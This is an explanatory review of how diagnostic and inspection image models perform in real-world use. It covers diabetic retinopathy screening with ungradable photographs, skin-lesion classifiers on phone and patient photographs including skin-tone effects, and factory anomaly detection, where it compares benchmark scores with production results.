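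*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a later prospective study of the software in nine Thai primary care clinics, where specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The software still worked well in these ordinary clinics, with an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients for a further appointment, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

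### Counting the patients without a result

To measure the effect of ungradable photographs, researchers need another way to find out which of those patients have retinopathy. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) used eye examinations. Staff at a German diabetes centre photographed 1,716 patients without using eye drops. Within a week of the photograph, an ophthalmologist widened each patient's pupils and examined the retina directly, finding moderate or worse retinopathy in 313 patients.

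One of the products tested was IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for this disease to receive US approval. It returned no result for 571 patients, a third of the total, because 438 had photographs that were too poor and 133 had missing or incomplete sets. Among the 1,145 patients with a result, the software detected 165 of the 183 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 90%. Another 130 patients with the disease were in the group without a result. Disease was more common in that group (23%) than among patients with readable photographs (16%), so the patients without a result were not a random subset.

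Sensitivity for the whole clinic therefore depends on what happens to the patients without a result:

sensitivity = g × s + (1 − g) × a

Here g is the share of diseased patients who receive a result, s is the software's sensitivity among them, and a is the share of the remaining diseased patients who attend an eye examination. In the German data, g is 183/313, or 58%, and s is 90%. The table shows the sensitivity recomputed under different assumptions. The calculations treat the ophthalmologist's diagnosis as correct and assume that every patient the software flags attends an examination. In the third row, diseased and healthy patients are equally likely to attend.

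| Patients without a software result | Diseased patients found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 165 of 183 | 90% |
| Counted as missed | 165 of 313 | 53% |
| Referred, and half attend | 230 of 313 | 73% |
| Referred, and all attend | 295 of 313 | 94% |

The 53% figure understates the performance of a programme that refers everyone without a result, and the 90% figure leaves out two-fifths of the diseased patients. To reach 94%, the clinic would have to refer 900 of its 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because the software gave no answer. The centre specialised in diabetes and never used eye drops for the photographs, so other clinics may have fewer patients without a result. The software's failure rate was not unusually high, though, since an ophthalmologist grading the same photographs could assess only 71% of the patients.

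Much of the published evidence has the same omission. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, cite a review of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%, calculated from gradable images. These figures are good evidence that such software can grade a readable photograph. To estimate how many diseased patients a programme will find, a health service also needs to know g and a.

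### Handheld cameras in Indian homes

Many poorer countries can't provide a table-top camera and a trained photographer within reach of everyone with diabetes. In a survey across 20 sites in India, field workers with little training went from house to house and photographed people's eyes with a handheld camera, without drops to widen the pupils. Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, tested a commercial product on the survey's photographs of 20,489 eyes from 11,199 people. Its developers had trained it on photographs taken through widened pupils.

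The software labelled 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease as referable. Only 29.6% of the eyes it labelled referable had referable disease, partly because the disease was present in just 3.8% of all the eyes. It may have labelled some of the diseased eyes it missed as "ungradable", which would also have led to a hospital visit. When the researchers combined the diseased and ungradable eyes into one group needing referral, the software identified 72% of that group. It also referred 14% of the eyes without referable disease to hospital.

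Graders considered 16% of the eyes ungradable, but the share ranged from 1.5% to 38.8% across sites. Ungradable photographs don't explain all the differences in accuracy between sites. The software found 71% of the 91 diseased eyes at one site but only 26% of the 92 at another, where fewer photographs were ungradable. Going by the published percentages, photographs of at least 52 of those 92 eyes passed the software's quality check, and it labelled the eyes as not needing referral.

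The comparison was somewhat unfair to the software. The software analysed only photographs centred on the macula, as its instructions required, while the graders could use every picture of the eye. The graders also agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the software's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Nunez do Rio and colleagues call the results a worst-case scenario. Even so, the results are much worse than those from table-top cameras in clinics, and a health service that relied on the earlier studies would have greatly overestimated how well the software would perform.

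### Training on photographs from the same camera

The same group then trained a new system on images from the handheld camera. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2023), one network processes a photograph centred on the macula, another processes one centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and a final layer combines the two. The system had an AUROC of 0.985, a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%.

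This sensitivity is not directly comparable with the earlier 62.7% because the new test was easier in several ways. Other networks first sorted the photographs and chose the best one of each type for each eye. The test excluded eyes without a suitable pair, so the new figures, unlike the old ones, do not measure how the system would handle them. The researchers also used the test results to choose the operating point.

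The mix of patients changed too. To get more examples of disease, the researchers added 3,539 eyes that field workers had photographed in eye clinics. In this group 89% had referable disease, compared with 4.7% in the house-to-house group. The AUROC was about 0.955 within the house-to-house group and 0.953 within the clinic group, but 0.985 for the two combined. When the groups are combined, many of the comparisons that make up the AUROC are between a diseased eye from a clinic and a healthy eye from a home. These are easier, since 30% of the clinic eyes had proliferative disease but only 0.4% of the home eyes did. Any visible difference between photographs taken in the two settings could also have raised the combined figure.

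An AUROC of 0.955 on house-to-house photographs is still good, and it shows that handheld pictures taken without eye drops often contain enough information for a diagnosis. Training on local images probably accounts for part of the improvement, but the two studies can't show how much. The researchers split the data by patient, not by site, so the training and test photographs came from the same sites. A test at a new site would show whether the system can handle this kind of camera in general or only the conditions at those 20 sites.

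### Checking a system after deployment

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu, whereas most of these studies tested software before its widespread use. About once a quarter between 2019 and 2023, the team drew a random sample of photographs. The final set had one image from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, taken with three camera models. Three US ophthalmologists graded each image, and the team kept only those with a consensus grade.

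Among gradable images, the software's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It placed four severe cases in the moderate category, which still led to a referral. Judging by these percentages, it also rejected as ungradable the photographs of about a dozen of the 146 patients with severe disease. The programme refers everyone with an ungradable photograph, so all 146 received a referral. This is a strong result for a system in routine use, although several of the researchers worked for the system's developers, Google and its sister company Verily.

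The figures are informative because the sampling was random. If the team had checked only the photographs that the software flagged, it would have learned nothing about missed disease, and complaints alone would have given it only a few unrepresentative cases. The ophthalmologists themselves could not grade 13.1% of the photographs, so nobody knows how many of those patients had severe disease.

Samples of this size are also too small to reveal a sudden problem. The software graded only about seven severe cases per quarter. If it began missing one in five of them, about one in five quarterly samples would contain no misses. With 45 sites, there were only about three severe cases per site over the whole period, so a faulty camera at one clinic could easily escape notice. Tracking the share of rejected photographs at each site would give a faster warning of camera or lighting problems, because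 it needs no expert labels and every patient adds to the count. But it would not detect a failure like the one at the Indian survey site, where the software accepted the photographs and missed most of the disease.

### Three products on the same photographs

Good results for one product do not mean that its competitors will perform as well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial products on photographs of 500 eyes from 250 people in northern India. Because the products reported their results in different formats, the researchers compared them on whether they detected any retinopathy in each eye. Human graders found retinopathy in 27% of the eyes they could assess.

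The first product flagged 89% of the eyes. It caught 98% of the diseased ones, but its specificity was 14%, so it would have sent almost everyone to a specialist. The second flagged 26%, which was close to the correct total because its false alarms offset many of its misses. It found only about 60% of the diseased eyes. The third flagged 21%, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, and the researchers chose it for the next stage. A fourth product, which had US approval, left the study after an interim analysis found low specificity.

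All the products received the same photographs, so differences in cameras or patients cannot explain why their results differed. The first product's only fault may have been an unsuitable operating point, but its yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm this. Either way, a trial with 250 local patients was enough to rule out using the product as supplied.

The third product's developer then spent four months adapting it, partly to grade severity and detect macular oedema, before a health centre used it on 343 people. Its sensitivity for any retinopathy was probably about 65%, slightly lower than before. The paper reports that sensitivity rose to 99.6% and specificity fell to 64.7%, but these figures cannot be right, because the software flagged only 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189. Swapping the two figures fits the counts almost exactly, since 64.7% of 189 is 122 eyes, which leaves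 two false alarms. For referable disease, which matters more for treatment, the paper gives a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 98%. For macular oedema alone, the sensitivity was only 26.5%.

### What quality checks contribute, and what they cost patients

An automatic quality check is most useful while the patient is still in front of the camera. In the Tamil Nadu programme, staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used eye drops if all of them failed. Duggal and colleagues instead improved the room, where uncontrolled lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. After they sealed the windows, seated patients in the dark for at least two minutes and made other changes to the equipment and set-up, 4.4% were ungradable. These measures reduce rejections without lowering the quality standard.

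Retaking a failed photograph does not always produce a usable one. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based camera with a built-in quality check at a hospital in Liberia. Operators made up to two further attempts after a failed photograph, but about a quarter of the adults still had no usable image, mostly because of cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Of the 80 people with known diabetes in the final group, 28 had no gradable eye. The reported sensitivity of 90.9% comes from detecting 10 of 11 diseased patients, all of whom had at least one gradable eye. The specificity of 99.7% was measured mainly on people without known diabetes, an easier group than the patients a diabetes clinic would screen.

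How strict the check should be depends on what follows a rejection. Google's developers set a strict threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and their system in Tamil Nadu rejected 20.9% of photographs, compared with 13.1% for ophthalmologists. The software in Duggal and colleagues' health centre was lenient. Graders considered 50 eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts, but the software accepted 46 of the 50. A strict check sends more healthy people to hospital, but accepting clouded, unreadable photographs can lead to patients being wrongly told that their retinas are healthy.

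Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which marks poor photographs but still scores them. At the manufacturer's referral threshold, it detected only 70% of the diseased patients who had photographs. At a much lower threshold, it detected 94%. If the clinic also referred the 98 patients with no photograph, and everyone attended, it would find 296 of the 313 diseased patients with 766 referrals, compared with 295 with 900 referrals using IDx-DR. The researchers chose the lower threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD's advantage may be smaller elsewhere, but the result suggests that rejecting every poor photograph can lead to unnecessary referrals.

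In Tamil Nadu the software rejected photographs from 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Older people may also find it harder to travel to another appointment. Chen and Chen recommend that programmes report rejection rates by age, site and camera, and say whether a rejected photograph leads to a retake, eye drops, human review or referral.

Many referred patients never reach a specialist. In Duggal and colleagues' study, only nine of 64 referred patients saw one, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest. In Liberia, 218 of 739 people (29.5%) attended. If only 29.5% of the German patients without a result had attended, the clinic's sensitivity would have been about 65%, even if every flagged patient had been examined. The Liberian appointments were often worthwhile for other reasons, because doctors found cataracts in 88 of the 218 people and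 glaucoma, another cause of blindness, in 35.

Giving patients a result on the spot may improve attendance at follow-up appointments. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025) combined six studies in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* and found higher attendance after automated grading than after human grading. Most of the studies were not randomised, and clinics that introduced the software often also changed how they booked appointments. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who received automated grading attended within a month, compared with 39.6% of those who received human grading. Nearly half of the automated grading group still did not attend in that time, so a clinic that can use eye drops and repeat a failed photograph during the same visit will probably find more disease than one that refers all such patients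 elsewhere.

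## Skin lesions: from specialist images to phone photographs

Software that diagnoses skin disease may receive a much wider range of pictures than eye-screening software does, because anyone with a phone can photograph a mole, while photographing a retina takes special equipment. Yet developers have trained much of this software on the most standardised kind of picture. It is usually less accurate on phone photographs, but the patients and their diseases tend to change along with the camera, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the pictures themselves.

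### Three kinds of picture

A dermoscopic image comes from a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light that a doctor holds against the skin or just above it. The lighting is even, the lesion is centred, and the image shows fine structures that the naked eye would miss. Hairs and ink can still interfere with classification. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, so a model could learn to associate ink with cancer. Some developers curate the images further. For example, the system described in *MEL-IA* (Candela Córcoles, De Ramón Fernández and colleagues, 2026) erases hairs and increases contrast before classifying an image.

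Clinic photographs are ordinary close-ups taken by staff, often with a phone. They show more of the surrounding skin than specialist images do, can have glare and shadows, and may be taken at different distances from the lesion. Patients' own photographs vary even more. *Beyond Blur* (2026) lists differences in resolution, lighting, focal distance, angle and background clutter. The mix of cases also changes, because patients photograph rashes and spots that no doctor has yet judged worth recording.

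Accuracy can fall even when every image is dermoscopic. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 international challenge had a balanced accuracy (average sensitivity across diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar images but 58.8% on a set designed to reflect the variety seen in clinics. Newer models may cope better. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a recent study that tested doctors and PanDerm, a large pretrained skin model, on 1,117 cases that deliberately included rare lesions and images of variable quality. Using dermoscopic images alone, PanDerm chose the correct category out of nine in 72.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% for experts, according to Dermatology Times.

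### From dermatoscopes to phones

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) tested a model on images from a different type of device. They trained it on two public collections. HAM10000 contains dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia, and Derm7pt pairs dermoscopic images with ordinary close-ups. The collections supplied 11,259 images, which the researchers divided into training, tuning and test sets, keeping all images of a lesion in the same set. The external test used 1,376 phone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection. Staff, not patients, took these photographs during appointments, according to *PAD-UFES-20*, the paper that introduced the collection.

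The model also received each patient's age, sex and lesion site where available, and chose between four diagnoses: ordinary moles, benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths), melanoma (the most dangerous of the common skin cancers) and basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads. The main measure was macro-F1. For each diagnosis, F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct:

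F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Macro-F1, which weights the four diagnoses equally however rare they are, fell from 74.3% on the source test images to 54.9% on the phone photographs, averaged over five training runs. The average AUROC for separating each diagnosis from the other three fell only from 0.926 to 0.880. The table gives the results for each diagnosis, with source images first and phone photographs second.

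| | Share of images | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 70% → 18% | 87% → 76% | 93% → 51% | 90% → 61% | 0.93 → 0.89 |
| Benign keratosis | 11% → 17% | 74% → 66% | 72% → 46% | 73% → 54% | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Melanoma | 14% → 4% | 67% → 41% | 52% → 21% | 58% → 27% | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5% → 61% | 79% → 65% | 74% → 96% | 76% → 77% | 0.98 → 0.92 |

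Precision depends on the case mix, which had changed drastically. Even if the model's sensitivity and specificity for melanoma had stayed at their source values of 67% and 90%, the drop in melanoma's share of the images would have cut precision to about 21% and F1 to about 32%, not far above the measured F1 of 27%. But sensitivity, which does not depend on how common melanoma is, also fell by 26 points. The model labelled 43% of the melanomas in the phone photographs as moles.

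Melanoma's steady AUROC could hide some loss of ability, because melanoma may have been easier to distinguish from the other lesions in the phone photographs. Most of the other lesions in the source images were moles, which can closely resemble melanoma, while most in the phone photographs were basal cell carcinomas, which may look less like it.

Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew 52 images of each diagnosis from each test set to remove the effect of case mix on the scores. Macro-F1 was then 76.6% on the source images and 61.7% on the phone photographs. The gap shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8, so the proportions of the four diagnoses explained about a quarter of it. The rest can't all be due to phones, because the patients, countries and labelling rules also differed. For example, HAM10000's benign keratosis category is broader than the one in PAD-UFES-20. Balancing the test sets also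 doesn't remove the model's learned bias toward predicting moles, which may have had more influence when a photograph was unclear.

Models trained on phone photographs may also perform poorly on other collections. *DermAI* (2025) trained eight models on PAD-UFES-20, tested them across several datasets, and concluded that such models cannot be fully trusted in clinics.

### Sets of diagnoses and withheld answers

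A model that is less accurate on new images can still be useful if it flags doubtful answers. Shakir and colleagues tested two ways to do this, using only source images to set them up.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The researchers set aside some labelled source images and scored each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. Suppose 19 of these images show melanomas, and the 18th-lowest score among them is 0.85. A new melanoma image of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of scoring 0.85 or less. Including melanoma in the set whenever its probability is at least 0.15 will therefore catch 90% of such melanomas on average.

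Each diagnosis gets its own threshold this way. If the thresholds for the other three were all 0.30, an image the model rated 70% mole, 20% melanoma, 6% keratosis and 4% carcinoma would get the set "mole or melanoma". A doctor would then know melanoma was still possible.

The sets contained the right diagnosis for 90.4% of the source test images and 84.2% of the phone photographs, even though the sets for the phone photographs were larger, averaging 1.89 diagnoses compared with 1.56. The set contained a single diagnosis for 26% of the phone photographs and 51% of the source images.

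The lower coverage suggests that lesions with the same diagnosis looked different in the new images, were on different parts of the body, or came from patients of different ages. A change in the mix of diagnoses alone should have left coverage near 90%, because each diagnosis has its own threshold. Coverage on the phone photographs varied by about five points between training runs, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

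The researchers used selective classification, which withholds some of the model's answers. They combined several signs of uncertainty, such as low confidence and a large conformal set, into one risk score. The system accepted the model's answer when the score was below a threshold and sent the other cases to specialists.

| | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Source images, main threshold | 32.4% | 97.9% |
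| Phone photographs, main threshold | 11.5% | 93.0% |
| Phone photographs, looser threshold | 34.3% | 87.3% |

With the main threshold, the system would classify about 158 of the 1,376 phone photographs, 11 of them wrongly, and leave more than 1,200 to specialists. Loosening the threshold so that the system answered about a third of the cases, the same share as for the source images, made its error rate on those answers about six times as high as on the source images. The accuracy figures also give a missed melanoma the same weight as a mislabelled keratosis.

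Neither method deals with diseases missing from the model's list. Shakir and colleagues gave the model 362 photographs of lesions outside its four diagnoses and checked whether its confidence was lower on them than on the source images. Confidence separated the two groups no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and the best alternative signal reached only 0.60.

### The same lesion at three distances

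Researchers need several images of the same lesion to isolate the effect of image type. Chiou, Omiye and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, recruited 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic. Staff photographed most lesions in three ways, through a dermatoscope, from 15 cm and from 30 cm, and the main analysis used only lesions with a biopsy result. The patient, disease and label were therefore almost always the same across the three types of image.

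The published model DeepDerm was trained on both dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs. It recognised 37% of malignant lesions in dermoscopic images, 30% in photographs taken from 15 cm and 17% in those taken from 30 cm. Neither case mix nor skin tone can explain this fall. Another model, ModelDerm, was trained only on ordinary photographs and did worse on dermoscopic images, so a more detailed image helps only if the model was trained on similar ones. Both models did better from 15 cm than from 30 cm, so an app could ask users to move closer, as quality checks in eye screening prompt staff to retake a photograph.

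All four models tested did worse than in their original studies. ModelDerm's AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUROC of the melanoma detector ADAE fell much less, from 0.857 to 0.82. ADAE still detected 97% of melanomas, but it correctly ruled out melanoma in only 13% of the other lesions. A different decision threshold might have made it more useful. The dermatologists who ordered the biopsies were 79% accurate at telling malignant from benign lesions before seeing the results.

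### Adjusting for case mix at Stanford

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tried to measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from differences in case mix. They tested a Google model that chooses among 419 skin conditions, using up to six photographs and the patient's medical history. It had trained mainly on photographs taken by clinicians. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three diagnoses included the leading diagnosis from a panel of dermatologists.

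The model was right in 82.6% of held-out cases from its development data. At Stanford it was right in 73.6% of cases photographed by clinicians and 70.7% of those photographed by patients. The difference between the two Stanford groups could be due to chance. Infections were more common at Stanford than in the development data, while acne, eczema and moles were less common.

The adjustment is to give both datasets the same case mix and compare accuracy again. In this invented example, a model is tested on only two conditions.

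| | Eczema | Infection | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development clinic: share of cases | 80% | 20% | |
| Development clinic: accuracy | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| New clinic: share of cases | 50% | 50% | |
| New clinic: accuracy | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Accuracy is 14 points lower at the new clinic (70%) than at the development clinic (84%). Resampling the new clinic's cases to 80% eczema and 20% infection gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, so case mix appears to explain 12 of the 14 points. Resampling the development clinic's cases to half eczema and half infection gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%, so case mix appears to explain only nine. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the model is 10 points worse on infections at the new clinic, which lowers overall accuracy more when infections make up half the cases instead of a fifth. Resampling does not show why the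 model is worse on infections there.

Rikhye and colleagues resampled in both directions, with a similar result. Resampling the Stanford cases to match the development mix raised accuracy to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs, which closed the whole gap, and to 79.1% on patients' photographs. Resampling the development cases to match the Stanford mix lowered accuracy only to 78.9%, less than half of the way to the Stanford scores. Case mix clearly affects accuracy, but it explains the gap only when the Stanford cases are resampled. The resampled Stanford sets had 500 cases each, so their scores are uncertain by about five points either way.

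Even in the more favourable direction, the model did worse than the dermatologists on patients' photographs. Stanford's own dermatologists scored 88.9% on the resampled set, ten points above the model. In clear-cut cases, on which all three panel members agreed, the model was right for 82% of clinicians' photographs but only 72% of patients' photographs, while the dermatologists exceeded 90% on both. Who takes the picture may therefore have a real effect that the original overall scores did not show. A direct comparison would need both kinds of photograph of the same lesion. The study had 79 cases with both, but excluded them as too few to analyse and too hard to classify.

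In the same study, the researchers used a fifth of the Stanford cases for adaptation and recovered most of the loss when they tested on the rest.

| | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Scores recalibrated to Stanford's case mix | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained with randomly chosen Stanford cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with Stanford cases favouring unfamiliar conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
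| Final layer alone retrained on such cases, then recalibrated | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Stanford dermatologists | 77.8% | 86.8% |

On clinicians' photographs, random Stanford cases improved performance by less than two points, while cases chosen for their unfamiliar conditions improved it by 11. The lack of examples of those conditions apparently limited performance more than the differences in Stanford's pictures did. Retraining only the final layer also takes little compute, so a hospital with a few hundred well-chosen labelled cases could try it.

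### General-purpose models on patients' own photographs

Patients can now also show a photograph to a multimodal chatbot. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested three inexpensive models on SCIN, a collection of photographs that members of the public took themselves. For each of 78 cases, they compared a model's answer and one dermatologist's answer with the opinions of two other dermatologists.

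The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named the pair's leading diagnosis first 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the dermatologist. On a looser measure, which accepted any overlap between the lists of diagnoses, the model scored 68.4% and the dermatologist 74.4%. The scores were low partly because the selected cases were harder than average and the categories were very narrow, with separate labels, for example, for ringworm on different parts of the body. Nobody biopsied the lesions for the study, so the scores measure agreement between opinions.

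The models' confidence ratings were much less useful than their diagnoses. Ratings for their first answers averaged just over four on a scale of one to five, and barely differed between the cases dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. A service that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many of the hard ones.

### Skin tone

Large collections of skin images have mostly shown light skin. To test how this affects models, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of biopsied lesions on a range of skin tones. The AUROC of leading models was 29–40% lower on DDI than in their original studies, so a model that originally scored 0.90 would score between 0.54 and 0.64. Dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed to the drop. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recounts that training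 methods designed to make models more robust did not correct the problem without diverse images, but further training on such images narrowed the gap between skin tones.

DDI remains an important warning, but it has only 656 images, according to the later version of the paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). Doctors usually biopsy a lesion because it worries them, so the harmless lesions in DDI probably look more suspicious than most and are harder to classify. This selection may explain some of the overall fall in performance.

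Later results on skin tone are mixed. In Chiou and colleagues' data, ModelDerm was more accurate on medium and dark skin than on light skin (78% against 59%). Most of that advantage disappeared when performance was measured by F1 (0.57 against 0.53), which is less affected by differences in the proportion of cancers between the groups. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and the model's errors, but only 63 of their patients were recorded as having the two darkest skin types. Shakir and colleagues had no usable skin-tone labels.

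Most studies label skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. It was not designed as a general scale of skin tone, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites research that questions how consistently people apply it.

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled results from studies published between 2020 and 2025. They estimate an AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin (types I–III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV–VI). Their estimates by setting are 0.90 for specialist clinics, 0.85 for community care and 0.81 for smartphones.

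These differences are plausible, but the estimates are rough. The review compares settings across different studies, which had different models, diseases and patients, and its smartphone category allows images taken through clip-on dermatoscopes. Where studies did not report skin type, the review sometimes inferred it from the country. It also contains errors about individual studies. It lists DDI as having 1,850 images and an AUROC of 0.90, but the dataset is about a third of that size and became known for much lower scores. It also lists Chiou and colleagues' American dataset as Taiwanese.

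### Picture, case mix or patient

The evidence is most direct for image type, because DeepDerm found fewer than half as many cancers when nothing else changed. However, that result comes from one model and from careful photographs by clinic staff, so it doesn't show how much blur or bad lighting at home would add to the loss. Case mix also has a substantial effect, but estimates of its share of the loss range from about a quarter in the cross-device study to all of it in one direction at Stanford. Those estimates measure different things, since one study balanced four diagnoses and the other matched a much wider range of conditions.

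The effect of skin tone is the hardest to isolate. Most collections include few patients with darker skin, and these patients often differ from others in their diseases and in how they came to be photographed. ISIC Archive's *MILK10k Benchmark* pairs a close-up with a dermoscopic image of each lesion and records skin tone on its own six-level scale, so researchers can test whether switching from dermoscopic images to close-ups reduces accuracy more for some skin tones than for others. Most of its patients have mid-range skin tones, though, so it will provide the least evidence about the darkest skin, where uncertainty is greatest.

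## Factory inspection: from benchmark parts to production lines

A factory has more control over how its pictures are taken than a skin clinic does, but it has few pictures of defects, and a new defect may look unlike any earlier one. Most inspection models are therefore trained only on pictures of good parts, an approach called one-class anomaly detection. These models may flag a good part as defective because a lamp has dimmed or a camera has been knocked out of position.

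### How PatchCore finds a defect

PatchCore, published in 2022, is one of the most widely used methods of this kind. It uses a network pretrained on ImageNet without training it further. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) used the settings below to compare PatchCore with other methods.

1. PatchCore shrinks each picture of a good part to 256 × 256 pixels and runs it through the network. The middle layers divide the picture into a grid of 32 × 32 patches and describe each patch with a long list of numbers, called features, that reflect its texture and shape.
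2. It collects the patches from all the training pictures in a memory bank. With 200 pictures there would be about 205,000 patches. PatchCore keeps a tenth of them, chosen to preserve their variety.
3. For each patch p of a new part, it measures the distance from the patch's features f(p) to the most similar entry m in the bank: a(p) = min ‖f(p) − m‖.
4. It puts these distances back in their places on the grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. The result is an anomaly map, which shows where the part looks unusual. The score for the whole part comes from the largest distance, and the system rejects the part if the score exceeds a threshold.

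Suppose a patch had only two features, texture and brightness, and every patch of a good part was (5, 10). A scratch that changes the texture to 7 gives (7, 10), which is a distance of 2 from the good patch. If the lamp then dims, an unscratched patch might become (5, 7), which is a distance of 3. The good part now has a higher score than the scratched one had, because the distance does not depend on which feature changed. Any threshold low enough to catch the scratch before the lamp dimmed would now reject good parts.

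### Near-perfect scores on MVTec AD

In MVTec AD, a benchmark released in 2019, objects are typically centred, aligned and similar in size, against plain backgrounds and under even light, according to *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues, 2026). Its makers produced the defects by damaging real objects in a laboratory. Most recent datasets have only four or five types of defect, according to Baitieva and colleagues, while a production line can have more than 20.

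The best methods now have an AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec AD. Scores this high make it hard to tell good methods apart, and they can reflect tuning to this one dataset. SimpleNet is also nearly perfect on MVTec AD, but it scored 69.7% on VAD, a set of real production images, where the older PatchCore scored 88.0%.

Centre cropping, a habit in published tests, can raise scores further. Researchers cut off the edges of every picture before giving it to the model. Resizing a picture to 448 × 448 pixels and keeping the middle 392 × 392, for example, discards 23% of its area. This removes false alarms near the border, but a real system that did the same would miss any defect there.

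The other habit is to score a model on the test set throughout training and report the best result. The stopping point can greatly affect the score. In Baitieva and colleagues' tests on VAD, SimpleNet scored 68.4% after its full 160 rounds of training, but 82.5% when they used separate validation images to stop it after about 12. Using validation images to choose the stopping point is legitimate, unlike using test images, but theirs included defective parts, which a new production line may not have.

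### How many good parts pass

Baitieva and colleagues, who work for the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, avoided both habits in their comparison. They also reported a measure closer to what a factory needs. They set the threshold so that the system missed 2% of defective parts, then measured the share of good parts it passed. Those parts would need no further inspection.

| Dataset | Method | AUROC | Good parts passed at 2% missed defects |
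|---|---|---|---|
| MPDD (metal parts) | CSFlow | 96.8% | 82.8% |
| BTAD (industrial products) | PatchCore | 95.5% | 67.3% |
| SensumSODF (pills) | GLASS | 95.5% | 54.7% |
| VIADUCT, 12 categories | PatchCore | 86.5% | 49.6% |
| VAD (one product) | PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| VAD (one product) | MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% |

PatchCore has a slightly higher AUROC on VAD than on VIADUCT, but it passes only a third as many good parts on VAD. MSFlow has a lower AUROC than PatchCore on VAD but passes more good parts.

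An invented example shows how this can happen. A factory tests 100 defective parts, and 90 of them score higher than every good part. The other ten have faint defects, and their scores are spread over the same range as the good parts' scores. The AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. To miss only two defects, the system has to catch eight of the ten faint ones, and a threshold low enough to do that also rejects about 80% of the good parts. The faint defects determine how many good parts are rejected, but they make up only a tenth of the defects that AUROC averages over.

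If PatchCore's results on VAD carried over to a line that made 10,000 parts a day, 1% of them defective, the model would pass about 1,630 good parts and two defective ones each day. People would still have to check the other 8,400 or so, far more than one might expect from an AUROC of 88%.

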